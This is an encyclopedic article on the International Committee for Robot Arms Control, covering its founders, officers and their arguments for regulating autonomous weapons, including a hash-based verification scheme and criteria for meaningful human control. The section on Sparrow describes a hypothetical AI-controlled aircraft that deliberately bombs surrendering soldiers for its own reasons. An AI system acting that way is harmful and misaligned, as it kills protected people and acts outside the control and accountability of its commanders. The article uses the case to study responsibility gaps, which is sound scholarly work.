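# The International Committee for Robot Arms Control: Its Founders, Officers and Case for Regulating Autonomous Weapons

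## How ICRAC was founded and who has led it

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a small non-governmental organisation, made up mostly of academics, that campaigns for international limits on military robots. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded it in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. It later helped set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and since 2014 its members have argued at United Nations meetings for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its abbreviation is easily confused with that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a separate and much larger humanitarian body that also works on autonomous weapons.

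### The weapons, the law and the treaty

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), the founders' own account of ICRAC's beginnings, defines it in nearly the same way. A remotely controlled drone falls outside the definition because a distant operator watches the video and decides when to fire. A drone that only flies itself falls outside it too. Sharkey told a House of Lords inquiry that what matters is whether people have handed over the "critical functions" of identifying the target and deciding to kill (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

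Richard Moyes, who runs the British weapons-policy group Article 36, explained to the same inquiry how these weapons work. A commander activates the weapon over some area, and it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a stored "target profile". The sensor data therefore determine exactly where and when it strikes. Missile defences have worked this way for years, firing at radar signatures that match their profiles, and Moyes did not want to ban them. He worried more about loitering munitions such as the HAROP, which can circle for a long time in search of a target. A wider search area and a longer flight make it harder for the user to predict what the weapon will hit.

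Any such weapon has to satisfy international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. The two duties that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Both depend on circumstances that a sensor may not register. Moyes pointed out, for example, that even carrying a gun does not automatically make someone a lawful target. Sharkey gave the example of MANTIS, a German system that shoots down incoming mortar shells. The same equipment can work out where a shell came from, but a rocket sent straight back might land in the middle of a village. Someone would first have to ask who else is there (distinction), and then how much harm to them would be justified by silencing one mortar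 (proportionality).

States have held most of their discussions about autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states as of March 2025. According to UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, the treaty is meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions. The bans and restrictions are in five annexed protocols, and members can negotiate more, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore fit the treaty's design.

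CCW members decide by consensus, so one state can block a new protocol or prevent negotiations from opening. UNODA's *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) weighs the legitimacy that consensus confers against the progress it can prevent. *CCW Report*, published by the campaigners at Reaching Critical Will, complains more bluntly that states have systematically used consensus as a veto. CCW members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and have discussed the weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts since 2017. In November 2026 their Seventh Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, which the Red Cross (2026) publicly regretted.

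### Sheffield, 2009

Since the early 2000s, the roadmaps of all the US forces had included plans for weapons that would pick their own targets, Altmann and colleagues recall, but states had not begun to discuss the consequences when the founders met. The four had read one another's papers and discovered that they were all concerned about this. They met in Sheffield in September 2009, with one of them taking part electronically. The meeting lasted two days, according to New Scientist's *Campaign Asks For International Treaty To Limit War Robots* (2009).

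The founders came from different fields. Sharkey was professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, and of public engagement, at the University of Sheffield. His doctorate is in experimental psychology, and he had been chief judge of the television contest *Robot Wars*, according to his ICRAC profile. Altmann, of the Technical University of Dortmund, had spent 25 years on physics research for disarmament, including work on sensors for verifying peace agreements. Asaro, of The New School in New York, is a philosopher of science, technology and media who also holds a master's degree in computer science. Sparrow worked at the Centre for Human Bioethics at Monash University in Australia.

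Sharkey described the division of labour to the journalist Andrew Gibson, saying that he was no expert in ethics or law but could cover the technology (Gibson, 2010). He said that Altmann knew how states had regulated nuclear technology and nanotechnology, and that the philosophers worked in the just war tradition, which concerns when and how a war can be fought justly.

Altmann gave the fullest contemporary account of the founders' motives in an interview published in March 2010, when the four of them were still the committee's only members. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, Altmann (2010) explained that they worried about the accelerating trend to arm unmanned vehicles and about the number of civilians dying in American and British drone attacks in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. They also feared that computers would soon decide when and whom to kill. The first two worries had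 little to do with autonomy, because the drones used in attacks at that time were remotely controlled.

The mission statement is equally broad. In it, the founders call on the international community to urgently begin discussing an arms control regime for military robots, and they propose five topics. The first is the potential of these systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict. The second is a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The third is limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, and on any deployment of them that threatens other states. The fourth and fifth are bans on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons and on robot space weapons.

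Only the second point singles out autonomous weapons. The rest belong to classical arms control, and Altmann's interview makes the reasoning fairly clear. A government that can send machines in place of soldiers may be readier to go to war. Unmanned vehicles could become new carriers of nuclear weapons and so undermine the treaties that limit the older ones. Armed ground robots might fall outside the definitions of "tank" and "armoured combat vehicle" used in the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. These dangers would remain even if a human made every decision to fire.

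The founding drew press coverage, but governments had hardly responded by early 2010, Altmann said, although the founders regularly received invitations to speak at conferences, including military ones. Most researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence had not yet taken up the question. The robotics blog BotJunkie called the new committee well intentioned "But Kinda Ridiculous", and ICRAC included this verdict in its press archive with a note of Sharkey's reply.

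### Berlin, 2010

The committee next organised an expert workshop in Berlin on limiting armed robots, both remotely controlled and autonomous, with support from the German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. The organisers planned to invite most scholars who had written on the ethical, legal or security aspects of unmanned vehicles, along with some military researchers and planners, the Red Cross, a few politicians or their staff, and a handful of non-governmental organisations.

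The workshop took place in September 2010, although some sources point to October. The German foundation's project record, Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control for Robots*, gives the dates as 20–22 September. Gibson reported on the workshop while it was in progress that month, and a blog post, Moral Machines' *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), quoted its statement on 25 September. The founders also gave the month as September when they wrote about it in 2013. However, the New York Times, writing on 27 November, placed the meeting in the previous month, and ICRAC dates the endorsement of the statement to October 2010. ICRAC's date may reflect the collection of signatures after the workshop, or it may be a mistake.

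The Berlin statement is longer and more precise than the mission statement. Its central principle is that machines must not control or decide the use of force in conflict, and that at least one human must be personally and legally responsible for each such decision and its foreseeable consequences. This covers decisions to kill, injure or incapacitate a person, to open combat between military units and to start a war.

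From this the signatories derived an arms control regime in two parts. It would prohibit:

- the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robots;
- arming new kinds of autonomous or remotely controlled systems with nuclear weapons;
- the development, deployment and use of robotic space weapons.

Remotely controlled weapons would remain legal but restricted. The regime would limit their range, payload and endurance, cap the number any state could field in each class, and restrict armed unmanned systems below a minimum size.

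A long footnote allows for exceptions. Negotiators would have to define the terms precisely, and they might exempt uses of automation that have "long been customary", or cases where there is a compelling argument that automation is necessary to protect human life from an immediate threat. The signatories named no systems, but the exception would presumably cover the automatic defences that ships and bases already use against incoming missiles. They refused to extend it to military necessity in general. They held that states should reject the argument that robots need autonomy to defend themselves or defeat their opponents, and they would welcome it if the principle made armed robots less effective against one another. It is hard to say how far the exception would extend, because almost any defensive weapon protects somebody's life from an immediate threat.

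The participants adopted the text by majority vote. In a note above it, ICRAC acknowledges that they disagreed about its details and about the underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy, and that some could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. Of the 21 signatories, ten were based in Germany, five in the United States, four in Britain, and one each in the Netherlands and Australia. Nearly all came from universities and research institutes; one, Frank Sauer, worked at the German armed forces' university in Munich. In a derisive article, *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots*, The Register quoted Sharkey as conceding that there had been no consensus on all the issues. He did claim general agreement that states must act to prevent the indiscriminate use of armed robots. The statement is best read as the position of ICRAC and its closest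 allies in the field, not as evidence that experts in general had agreed.

### From committee to coalition

ICRAC lacked experience of getting treaties made. Moyes, who had taken part in the campaigns that won international bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, approached the committee early on and took its concerns to other organisations. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch came to ICRAC to discuss autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law, and the two began to work together.

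In October 2012, Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and Article 36 met in New York with the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, a scientists' disarmament group. They decided to form a coalition to press for a new treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. In November, Human Rights Watch published a report, *Losing Humanity*, and three days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. According to Altmann and colleagues, governments began discussing the subject in earnest at that point.

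The coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the British Parliament on 23 April 2013. Asaro photographed Sharkey there beside Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. The picture accompanies Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013).

Joining the coalition gave ICRAC allies and a wider reach but narrowed its public demands. The treaty the coalition agreed in New York to seek would cover only fully autonomous weapons, leaving out the remotely controlled drones, nuclear-armed robots and robots in space that take up much of the Sheffield and Berlin texts. ICRAC never withdrew its wider aims. It still publishes the 2009 mission statement unaltered, and Altmann continued to argue for limits on remotely controlled weapons in his own work.

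### Officers and members

Sharkey chaired the committee for most of its history. An older version of ICRAC's members page, still in circulation, lists the officers who served under him. A copy of the organisation's "About" page stored in May 2026 lists the current officers.

| Office | ICRAC, older members page (undated) | ICRAC, "About" page (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Noel Sharkey | Peter Asaro |
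| Emeritus chair | none | Noel Sharkey |
| Vice-chairs | Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Denise Garcia | Jürgen Altmann, Elke Schwarz, Lucy Suchman |
| IT secretary | Frank Sauer | Laura Nolan |
| Membership secretary | Amanda Sharkey | Rune Saugmann Andersen |

Asaro succeeded Sharkey as chair between June 2023 and September 2025, though ICRAC appears to have published no date for the handover. Asaro was still vice-chair when he spoke for ICRAC at CCW consultations on 19 August 2019. On 8 June 2023 Sharkey introduced himself to the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee as "now chairman". By September 2025 ICRAC was listing Asaro as chair and Sharkey as emeritus chair. Schwarz probably also took office after mid-2023, since her *Written Evidence (AIW0009)* to the same inquiry describes her only as a member of ICRAC.

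Officers' titles in other sources may be unreliable. A copy of ICRAC's profile *Peter Asaro* saved in February 2026 still lists him as vice-chair, while a copy from September 2026 lists him as chair. His university calls him "Co-Chair" in The New School's *Peter Asaro*, and at least one widely used online encyclopaedia still lists Sharkey as chairman. ICRAC's members page of September 2025 also keeps old labels beside the names of two ordinary members, "IT Secretary" for Sauer and "Vice-Chair" for Amanda Sharkey. The older list gives Amanda Sharkey a different post, so she may have been vice-chair for a time between the two lists.

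The newer officers have shifted the leadership towards the social sciences. Schwarz is a professor of political theory at Queen Mary University of London who studies the ethics of war and military technology, according to the Alan Turing Institute. Suchman, who signed the Berlin statement, is an anthropologist of science and technology at Lancaster University and has written on communication between people and machines, according to a list of women experts from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015). ICRAC's members page gives only affiliations for the two secretaries. Nolan is independent and based in Ireland, and Saugmann Andersen is at the University of Tampere in Finland. Asaro, Schwarz and Thompson Chengeta, of the universities of Johannesburg and Oxford, also act as liaisons to the campaign.

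ICRAC listed 38 members, including officers, in September 2025. Seven of them had signed the Berlin statement. Most members work at universities, but the list also includes Moyes of Article 36, Wim Zwijnenburg of the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan of Mines Action Canada. Moyes was coordinating the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2023, so the committee is not clearly separate from the coalition it helped to found.

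Much less is public about how ICRAC runs itself. Its "About" page contains no budget, list of donors or rules for choosing officers. In their 2013 account, ICRAC's founders name only two backers, the foundations that supported the Berlin workshop, and thank them only for that event. The only hint of elections is in the biography in Aarhus University's *Noel Sharkey*, which describes him as "chair elect". This may mean that the members voted for him, or it may be a loose use of the phrase.

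## What the four founders argue

All four founders want states to prohibit autonomous weapons, but their arguments differ, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to another. Altmann and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that they had "different as well as shared concerns".

### Sharkey on what machines cannot judge

Sharkey argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that robots cannot meet the legal duties of distinction or proportionality, and that it would be hard to decide who was accountable when they failed. He concluded that states should ban autonomous lethal targeting.

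Sharkey gave most detail on distinction. A robot's sensors may show that something is a human being but little more, and British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. A programmer would also need a definition of "civilian" precise enough to turn into code. The law has no such definition. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Even with good sensors and a good definition, a robot would lack the common sense to understand what was happening on a battlefield. One of his examples was the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that dives on any radar that isn't in its database of friendly ones. It cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

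Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is how to attack with the least incidental harm, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In an attack near a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the number of children killed from 200 to 50. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. Sharkey held that this is a qualitative judgement that only an experienced and accountable commander should make.

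His main opponent was Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Robots and Respect* (Sparrow, 2016) fairly summarizes Arkin's case. A robot can take more risks than a soldier to be sure of its target. It feels no fear or anger and need not share human cognitive biases. In time, it may also have better sensors and combine information faster. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any action forbidden by the laws of war. He compared robots with real soldiers rather than ideal ones, citing a report by the US Surgeon General's Office on the battlefield ethics of troops in Iraq. He saw a strong reason to use robots if they would kill fewer civilians than those troops did.

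Sharkey replied that the governor had no sensors of its own and relied entirely on systems that other people had yet to build. He also objected to Arkin's use of the word "guilt" for a number that rises with each ethical violation the system registers. Once the number passes a fixed maximum, the system permits no lethal action and the weapon stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and suggested "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't show that the mechanism would fail, and a disabler might save lives whatever its name. A more damaging point, which Sharkey mentioned only in passing, is that the machine depends on people to tell it that a violation has occurred.

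Sharkey and Arkin debated at the first CCW expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014. Sharkey (2014) writes in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that they argued about the technical obstacles to obeying international humanitarian law, and that he proposed that states reframe autonomy in terms of human control. His account leaves out Arkin's side. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2014) hoped for fewer civilian casualties but left open how far robots could match soldiers in obeying the law. The two were closer than their rhetoric suggests, since both accepted that the machines were not ready, but they disagreed about whether to keep developing them.

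Better machine perception has since weakened part of Sharkey's argument. Computer vision improved greatly after 2012, largely because engineers trained systems on examples instead of writing definitions. The lack of a definition of "civilian" that programmers could write in code is therefore a smaller obstacle than he supposed, although someone still has to label the examples correctly. He expected machines to achieve at most limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years, which now looks far too cautious. By 2016 Sparrow accepted that existing systems could reliably tell military from civilian equipment in settings such as air combat and anti-submarine warfare.

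People are harder to classify than submarines. Sparrow pointed out that a badly wounded soldier separated from his comrades may look just like one lying in ambush, and a sharper image may not distinguish them. The hard proportionality problem and the question of accountability do not depend on perception. A machine that could see everyone in a village would still need some basis for deciding how many of them it could justifiably kill to destroy one mortar.

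### Asaro on the duty to decide

Asaro's argument does not require machines to fail. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separated the empirical question of whether a machine could make lethal decisions well from the moral question of whether it should make them. His answer to the moral question runs roughly as follows:

- Killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
- To ensure that it is not arbitrary, someone must consider the particular case and judge whether the rules justify force.
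- Only a responsible human being can make that judgement, and an officer may delegate it only to another responsible human being.
- Therefore nobody may delegate it to a machine.

Much of the founders' case depends on the claim that applying the law takes human judgement. Asaro defended it with the Red Cross's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking part in hostilities. The act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must be acting in support of one side and against the other. A villager who shoots at marauding soldiers to protect his family does not meet the last condition, but an attacker has to understand why he is shooting to recognise this. Asaro also claimed that human judgement exceeds "any conceivable system of fixed rules or any computational system". His argument did not need that claim, which looks harder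 to defend now than it did in 2012.

If a machine judged such cases better than soldiers, insisting on a human decision would seem to cause more civilian deaths. Asaro replied that an accurate system could advise a person, who would still decide. This works when there is time to take advice. But Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, had already predicted that some combat would become too fast for human decisions, and that enemies would attack the communications between a weapon and its operator. In those conditions an advisory system can't replace an autonomous one, so following Asaro's principle would be a real military disadvantage and might also do humanitarian harm. Asaro was willing to discuss exemptions for borderline cases such as anti-missile defences, but not to give up the principle.

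The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman raised a different difficulty, writing that the objection to removing humans from the firing decision rests on a moral principle that "one either accepts or does not". Asaro answered that the principle is already implicit in the law, which assigns duties to human agents throughout. That gives it a firmer basis than intuition alone. However, the drafters of the Geneva Conventions only had human soldiers to write for, so their wording may be little evidence of what they would have thought of machines.

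### Sparrow on responsibility

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* appeared two years before the Sheffield meeting. Its premise is that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Without that, Sparrow wrote, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He imagined an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system does this for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did the same could be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should be charged when the system does it.

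He thought it unfair to blame the programmers unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience may also act in ways its makers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An artillery officer knows that shells sometimes land off target and answers for the deaths when they do. Sparrow conceded that if autonomy meant only unpredictability, the comparison with artillery might be close enough. But the new weapons would select their own targets, and he argued that the more they did so, the less control the officer would have over who died and the less fair it would be to punish the officer.

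That leaves the machine itself. Sparrow argued that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse, so damaging a robot or cutting off its power would not count as punishment. If a machine could suffer in this way, it would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so the army would gain nothing by replacing its soldiers with such machines.

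Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. Sparrow compared it with the use of child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do. He concluded that deploying such a weapon would be unethical, because whoever does so must wrong either its victims, by holding nobody responsible, or the officer, by punishing him for something he could not control.

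Several critics have tried to close the gap. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggested that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine did, in return for the prestige of the office. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, proposed sharing responsibility across the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal partly answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since an officer who volunteers for this burden can hardly object to carrying it. It is less clear that the officer would be guilty of the crime rather than merely punished for it. A simpler and perhaps stronger reply is that anyone who releases a weapon knowing that it sometimes bombs surrendering soldiers is reckless, and is to blame in the same way as any other reckless person.

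By 2016 Sparrow had come to suspect that his argument depended on a richer notion of autonomy than most weapons would satisfy. Some weapons in development seemed to him to have no agency at all, so they only carried out their commanders' intentions. The weapons that Moyes described to the House of Lords, which strike whatever matches a stored target profile, appear to be of this kind.

### Sparrow on respect

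In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow conceded to Arkin that autonomous weapons might distinguish targets more reliably than people do when used against ships, tanks or aircraft within a carefully drawn "kill box". He still rejected Arkin's standard of comparison, which was how soldiers actually behave. Soldiers are able to avoid targeting civilians, he argued, so it is reasonable to demand that they always do. The fact that other soldiers would have killed three civilians does not excuse negligently killing two.

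Sparrow's new argument drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and maintain an "interpersonal" relationship with him. When a machine selects the victim, nobody seems to have that relationship with him. Sparrow then raised a serious objection to his own argument, which is that a robot may be only a tool, in which case the officer who launches it does the killing. She does not know whom she will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. The objection also applies to Asaro's argument, because launching a weapon into a kill box is a deliberate human decision. Asaro could answer that the missile officer has at least chosen a particular target.

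Sparrow's solution was to ask what using such a weapon expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for their humanity. Convention partly settles which acts show contempt, and Sparrow took public hostility to killer robots as evidence that most people already see using them as such an act. He thought this was enough to justify a ban, but admitted that it made the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". The weakness is that conventions change, so the argument would lose its main support if people became used to these weapons, as they have to other ways of killing at a distance.

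Appeals to dignity face similar doubts. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would dehumanise their targets by reducing people to data points. But Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, noted that several writers had criticised the campaign's reliance on dignity. She is a member of ICRAC, so the debate is not simply between the committee and its opponents.

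### Altmann on war at machine speed

Altmann is more concerned with relations between states. He and Frank Sauer argued that autonomous weapons would cause an arms race and make crises harder to control. Weapons that do not have to wait for a distant operator react faster, so if one state deploys them, its rivals will feel compelled to follow. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) expected the technology to spread easily because many components are civilian and anyone can copy software. By their count, the number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

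Their central example is a severe political crisis in which two states have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. If one swarm's sensors pick up a glint of sunlight and its software classifies it as a rocket flame, the swarm evades or counter-attacks. The opposing software detects a real threat and responds, and the two states may be fighting before any officer can check the first signal. Neither side could have tested for this beforehand, because rivals do not rehearse with each other's software.

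The evidence for this risk of escalation comes mostly from other fields. In 2011 the pricing algorithms of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. High-speed trading programs contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which ended when automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority could impose such a pause on warring states. During the Cold War, sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident both produced false warnings of nuclear attack, but people had time to discover the mistakes. These analogies make escalation plausible but don't show how likely it is. Johnson, in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, also warned of "use-them-or-lose-them" situations between nuclear powers.

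Altmann and Sauer recognised that armies have a reason to keep people in charge even without a treaty, since none wants weapons that could start a war by mistake, but they thought competition would outweigh it. They quoted Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that his country would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events moved too fast for people to react, but might have to reconsider if a rival were less restrained. They also conceded that their escalation mechanism would not apply when only one side had autonomous weapons.

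Altmann and Sauer considered a narrower agreement, which would keep swarms apart and put nuclear weapons off limits. They dismissed it because states would lose too much military capability to accept it. This is hard to reconcile with their preference for a complete ban, under which states would lose even more. Their best defence is that in 2017 there was not yet a clear division between states that had the weapons and states that did not.

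### How a ban might be verified

Any arms control treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify because autonomy is mostly software. An autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can look identical, and a state could change the program minutes after an inspector left. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) accepted that inspectors could not prove that a weapon had no autonomous mode. They proposed instead to verify that a person had ordered each attack.

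Under their scheme, the operator's console would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A sealed device, which they called a "glass box" because its design would be public, would then compute a hash of this record, a short code that changes if even one bit of the record changes. The box would store the hash with the time of the command to attack.

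The state would keep the full record, and a treaty organisation would periodically collect only the hashes and times, which reveal nothing about the operation. Investigators of a suspicious attack could ask the state for its record, recompute the hash and check that it matched the one the organisation had collected. A second box on the weapon would log when the weapon fired and receive the hash from the console. If the weapon fired before the recorded command, that command could not have caused the attack.

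This would make it difficult to alter a record afterwards. It would not prove that the operator had thought about the decision, because someone who approves every target the computer suggests also leaves a valid record. It also would not stop a state from secretly preparing an autonomous mode and switching it on when war began. Gubrud and Altmann answered that effective autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post written with Altmann, Gubrud (2014) added routine inspections and national intelligence as safeguards.

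The two men considered their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at non-strategic military targets, but wrote that states might need stronger measures for weapons of strategic concern. Those weapons surely include swarms that could threaten nuclear forces, so the scheme offers the least assurance about some of the weapons that worry Altmann most.

### If the weapon never missed

If a weapon never mistook a civilian for a combatant, Sharkey's argument about distinction would fail, but his points about proportionality and accountability would remain. Sparrow's responsibility gap would matter less, because the atrocity in his example would be far less likely. His argument from respect would hold as long as the public revulsion behind it lasted. Asaro's argument would be unaffected, because he explicitly ruled out replacing human judgement however well machines perform.

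Altmann's argument might even be stronger if the weapons worked well, because rivals would have more reason to copy them. A swarm with perfect sensors would not mistake sunlight for a rocket, but it could still misinterpret a sudden manoeuvre.

The founders also differ over remotely controlled weapons. Asaro saw some benefit in remote operation because it removes soldiers from danger, and so from much of the fear and stress that lead to mistakes, while leaving lethal decisions to people, as his principle requires. Altmann worried that such weapons would make war easier, even with careful and accountable pilots. According to the founders' 2013 editorial, he would have preferred to ban all new armed unmanned vehicles, including remotely controlled ones. He conceded that states were unlikely to agree to this soon and proposed limits on remotely controlled vehicles as a fallback.

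## What ICRAC means by human control of weapons

The founders want a person to decide on every use of force. But a person can take part in an attack without deciding much, like the operator in Gubrud and Altmann's verification scheme who approves whatever the computer suggests. Since 2018, ICRAC has tried to specify for CCW states what the operator must know and do to really make the decision.

### From autonomy to control

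Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate in 2013. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, derived it from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

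Many states accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than a ban. In ICRAC's fourth working paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), two of its members, Daniele Amoroso of the University of Cagliari and Guglielmo Tamburrini of the University of Naples, argued that diplomats could understand the phrase without technical training and that it was vague enough to bridge their differences. It also spared them from settling where automation ends and autonomy begins. That dispute mattered because a state can choose a definition that suits it. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction". A government using that definition could support strict limits on autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owned.

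Speaking for ICRAC (2018) in August, Schwarz told CCW states that complex definitions were leading them in the wrong direction. She urged them to concentrate on the critical functions of selecting targets and applying force, which would also reassure anyone worried about civilian robotics. Sharkey, also speaking for ICRAC (2018), had taken a stricter position that April, arguing that nobody can have meaningful human control of an autonomous weapon because a weapon under such control would no longer be autonomous. So a rule requiring such control over all weapons would ban autonomous ones without having to define them.

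ICRAC also objects to the usual terms for human involvement. A person "in the loop" must act before the weapon fires, while one "on the loop" watches and can step in. The Dutch government has argued for a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. These terms describe where the person is in the process, but not what that person knows or whether there is time to think. In March 2019 Asaro, speaking for ICRAC (2019), cited Einstein's advice that explanations should be as simple as possible but no simpler, and said "human in the loop" was too simple. He thought a separate account of every weapon in every context would be far too complex.

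### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted a scale from engineering research on how people supervise machinery:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
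5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

He judges these levels using a distinction that Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Automatic reasoning is quick and handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberative reasoning is slow, needs attention and memory, and is easily disrupted by stress. Automatic reasoning starts first, but it is poorly suited to assessing targets. People who rely on it suppress doubt and invent intentions, so an observer who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may be certain that they are loading rifles. They also overlook missing evidence. For example, they may assume that a man firing a rifle is hostile because they have not noticed the wolf hunting his goats.

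Automatic reasoning also makes people prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and not look for evidence against it. This is Sharkey's main reason for rejecting level 3. He cited an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

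At level 4, the weapon attacks unless somebody objects in time. This adds time pressure and reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Sharkey's example was the US Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. He rejected level 5, called level 1 the ideal, and accepted level 2 only if the operator really deliberates about the options. He worried that operators given a ranked list might simply take the first entry, which would turn level 2 into level 3.

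The verdicts are broader than the evidence, because Cummings's result concerns only cases in which the computer was wrong. To choose between levels, a commander would also need to know how often the computer is wrong and how many human errors its good recommendations prevent.

### Three conditions

Asaro gave states a shorter test in the March 2019 statement. Under its three conditions:

- a human commander or operator has full awareness of the target area for each attack, and can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning;
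- that person thinks actively about every attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might harm;
- there is a means of rapidly suspending or aborting every attack.

Sharkey had presented almost the same list in April 2018, with the word "ideally" in front of it, and Asaro offered it only as a starting point for negotiating a treaty. Some of it would need redrafting. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, for instance, so the third condition makes sense only if an "attack" means the whole barrage. The Red Cross (2019) had a similar but less demanding list of requirements for people who supervise autonomous systems: situational awareness, a mechanism for intervening and enough time to intervene. ICRAC wants enough time to deliberate, which is usually longer.

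The statement also distinguishes control in use from control by design. Control in use covers what the operator must do in a particular attack, under the law on targeting. Control by design means that the weapon itself must be unable to operate without meaningful human control. In 2018 ICRAC called a weapon that fails this test "illegal per se". By March 2019 it said instead that such a weapon "should be prohibited", which is easier to defend because it does not assume that existing law already bans the weapon.

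Neither kind of control can replace the other. Schwarz warned in August 2018 against treating weapons reviews and good design as human control, because the designers are not there when the weapon fires. The design requirement is also hard to verify, a problem that Gubrud and Altmann faced.

### Working Paper 4

Amoroso and Tamburrini asked what a person would have to do to meet each of the objections to autonomous weapons. To prevent unlawful attacks, the person must serve as a fail-safe who can stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. To close the responsibility gap, the person must be involved enough to answer for a breach of the law. To protect human dignity, a moral agent must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

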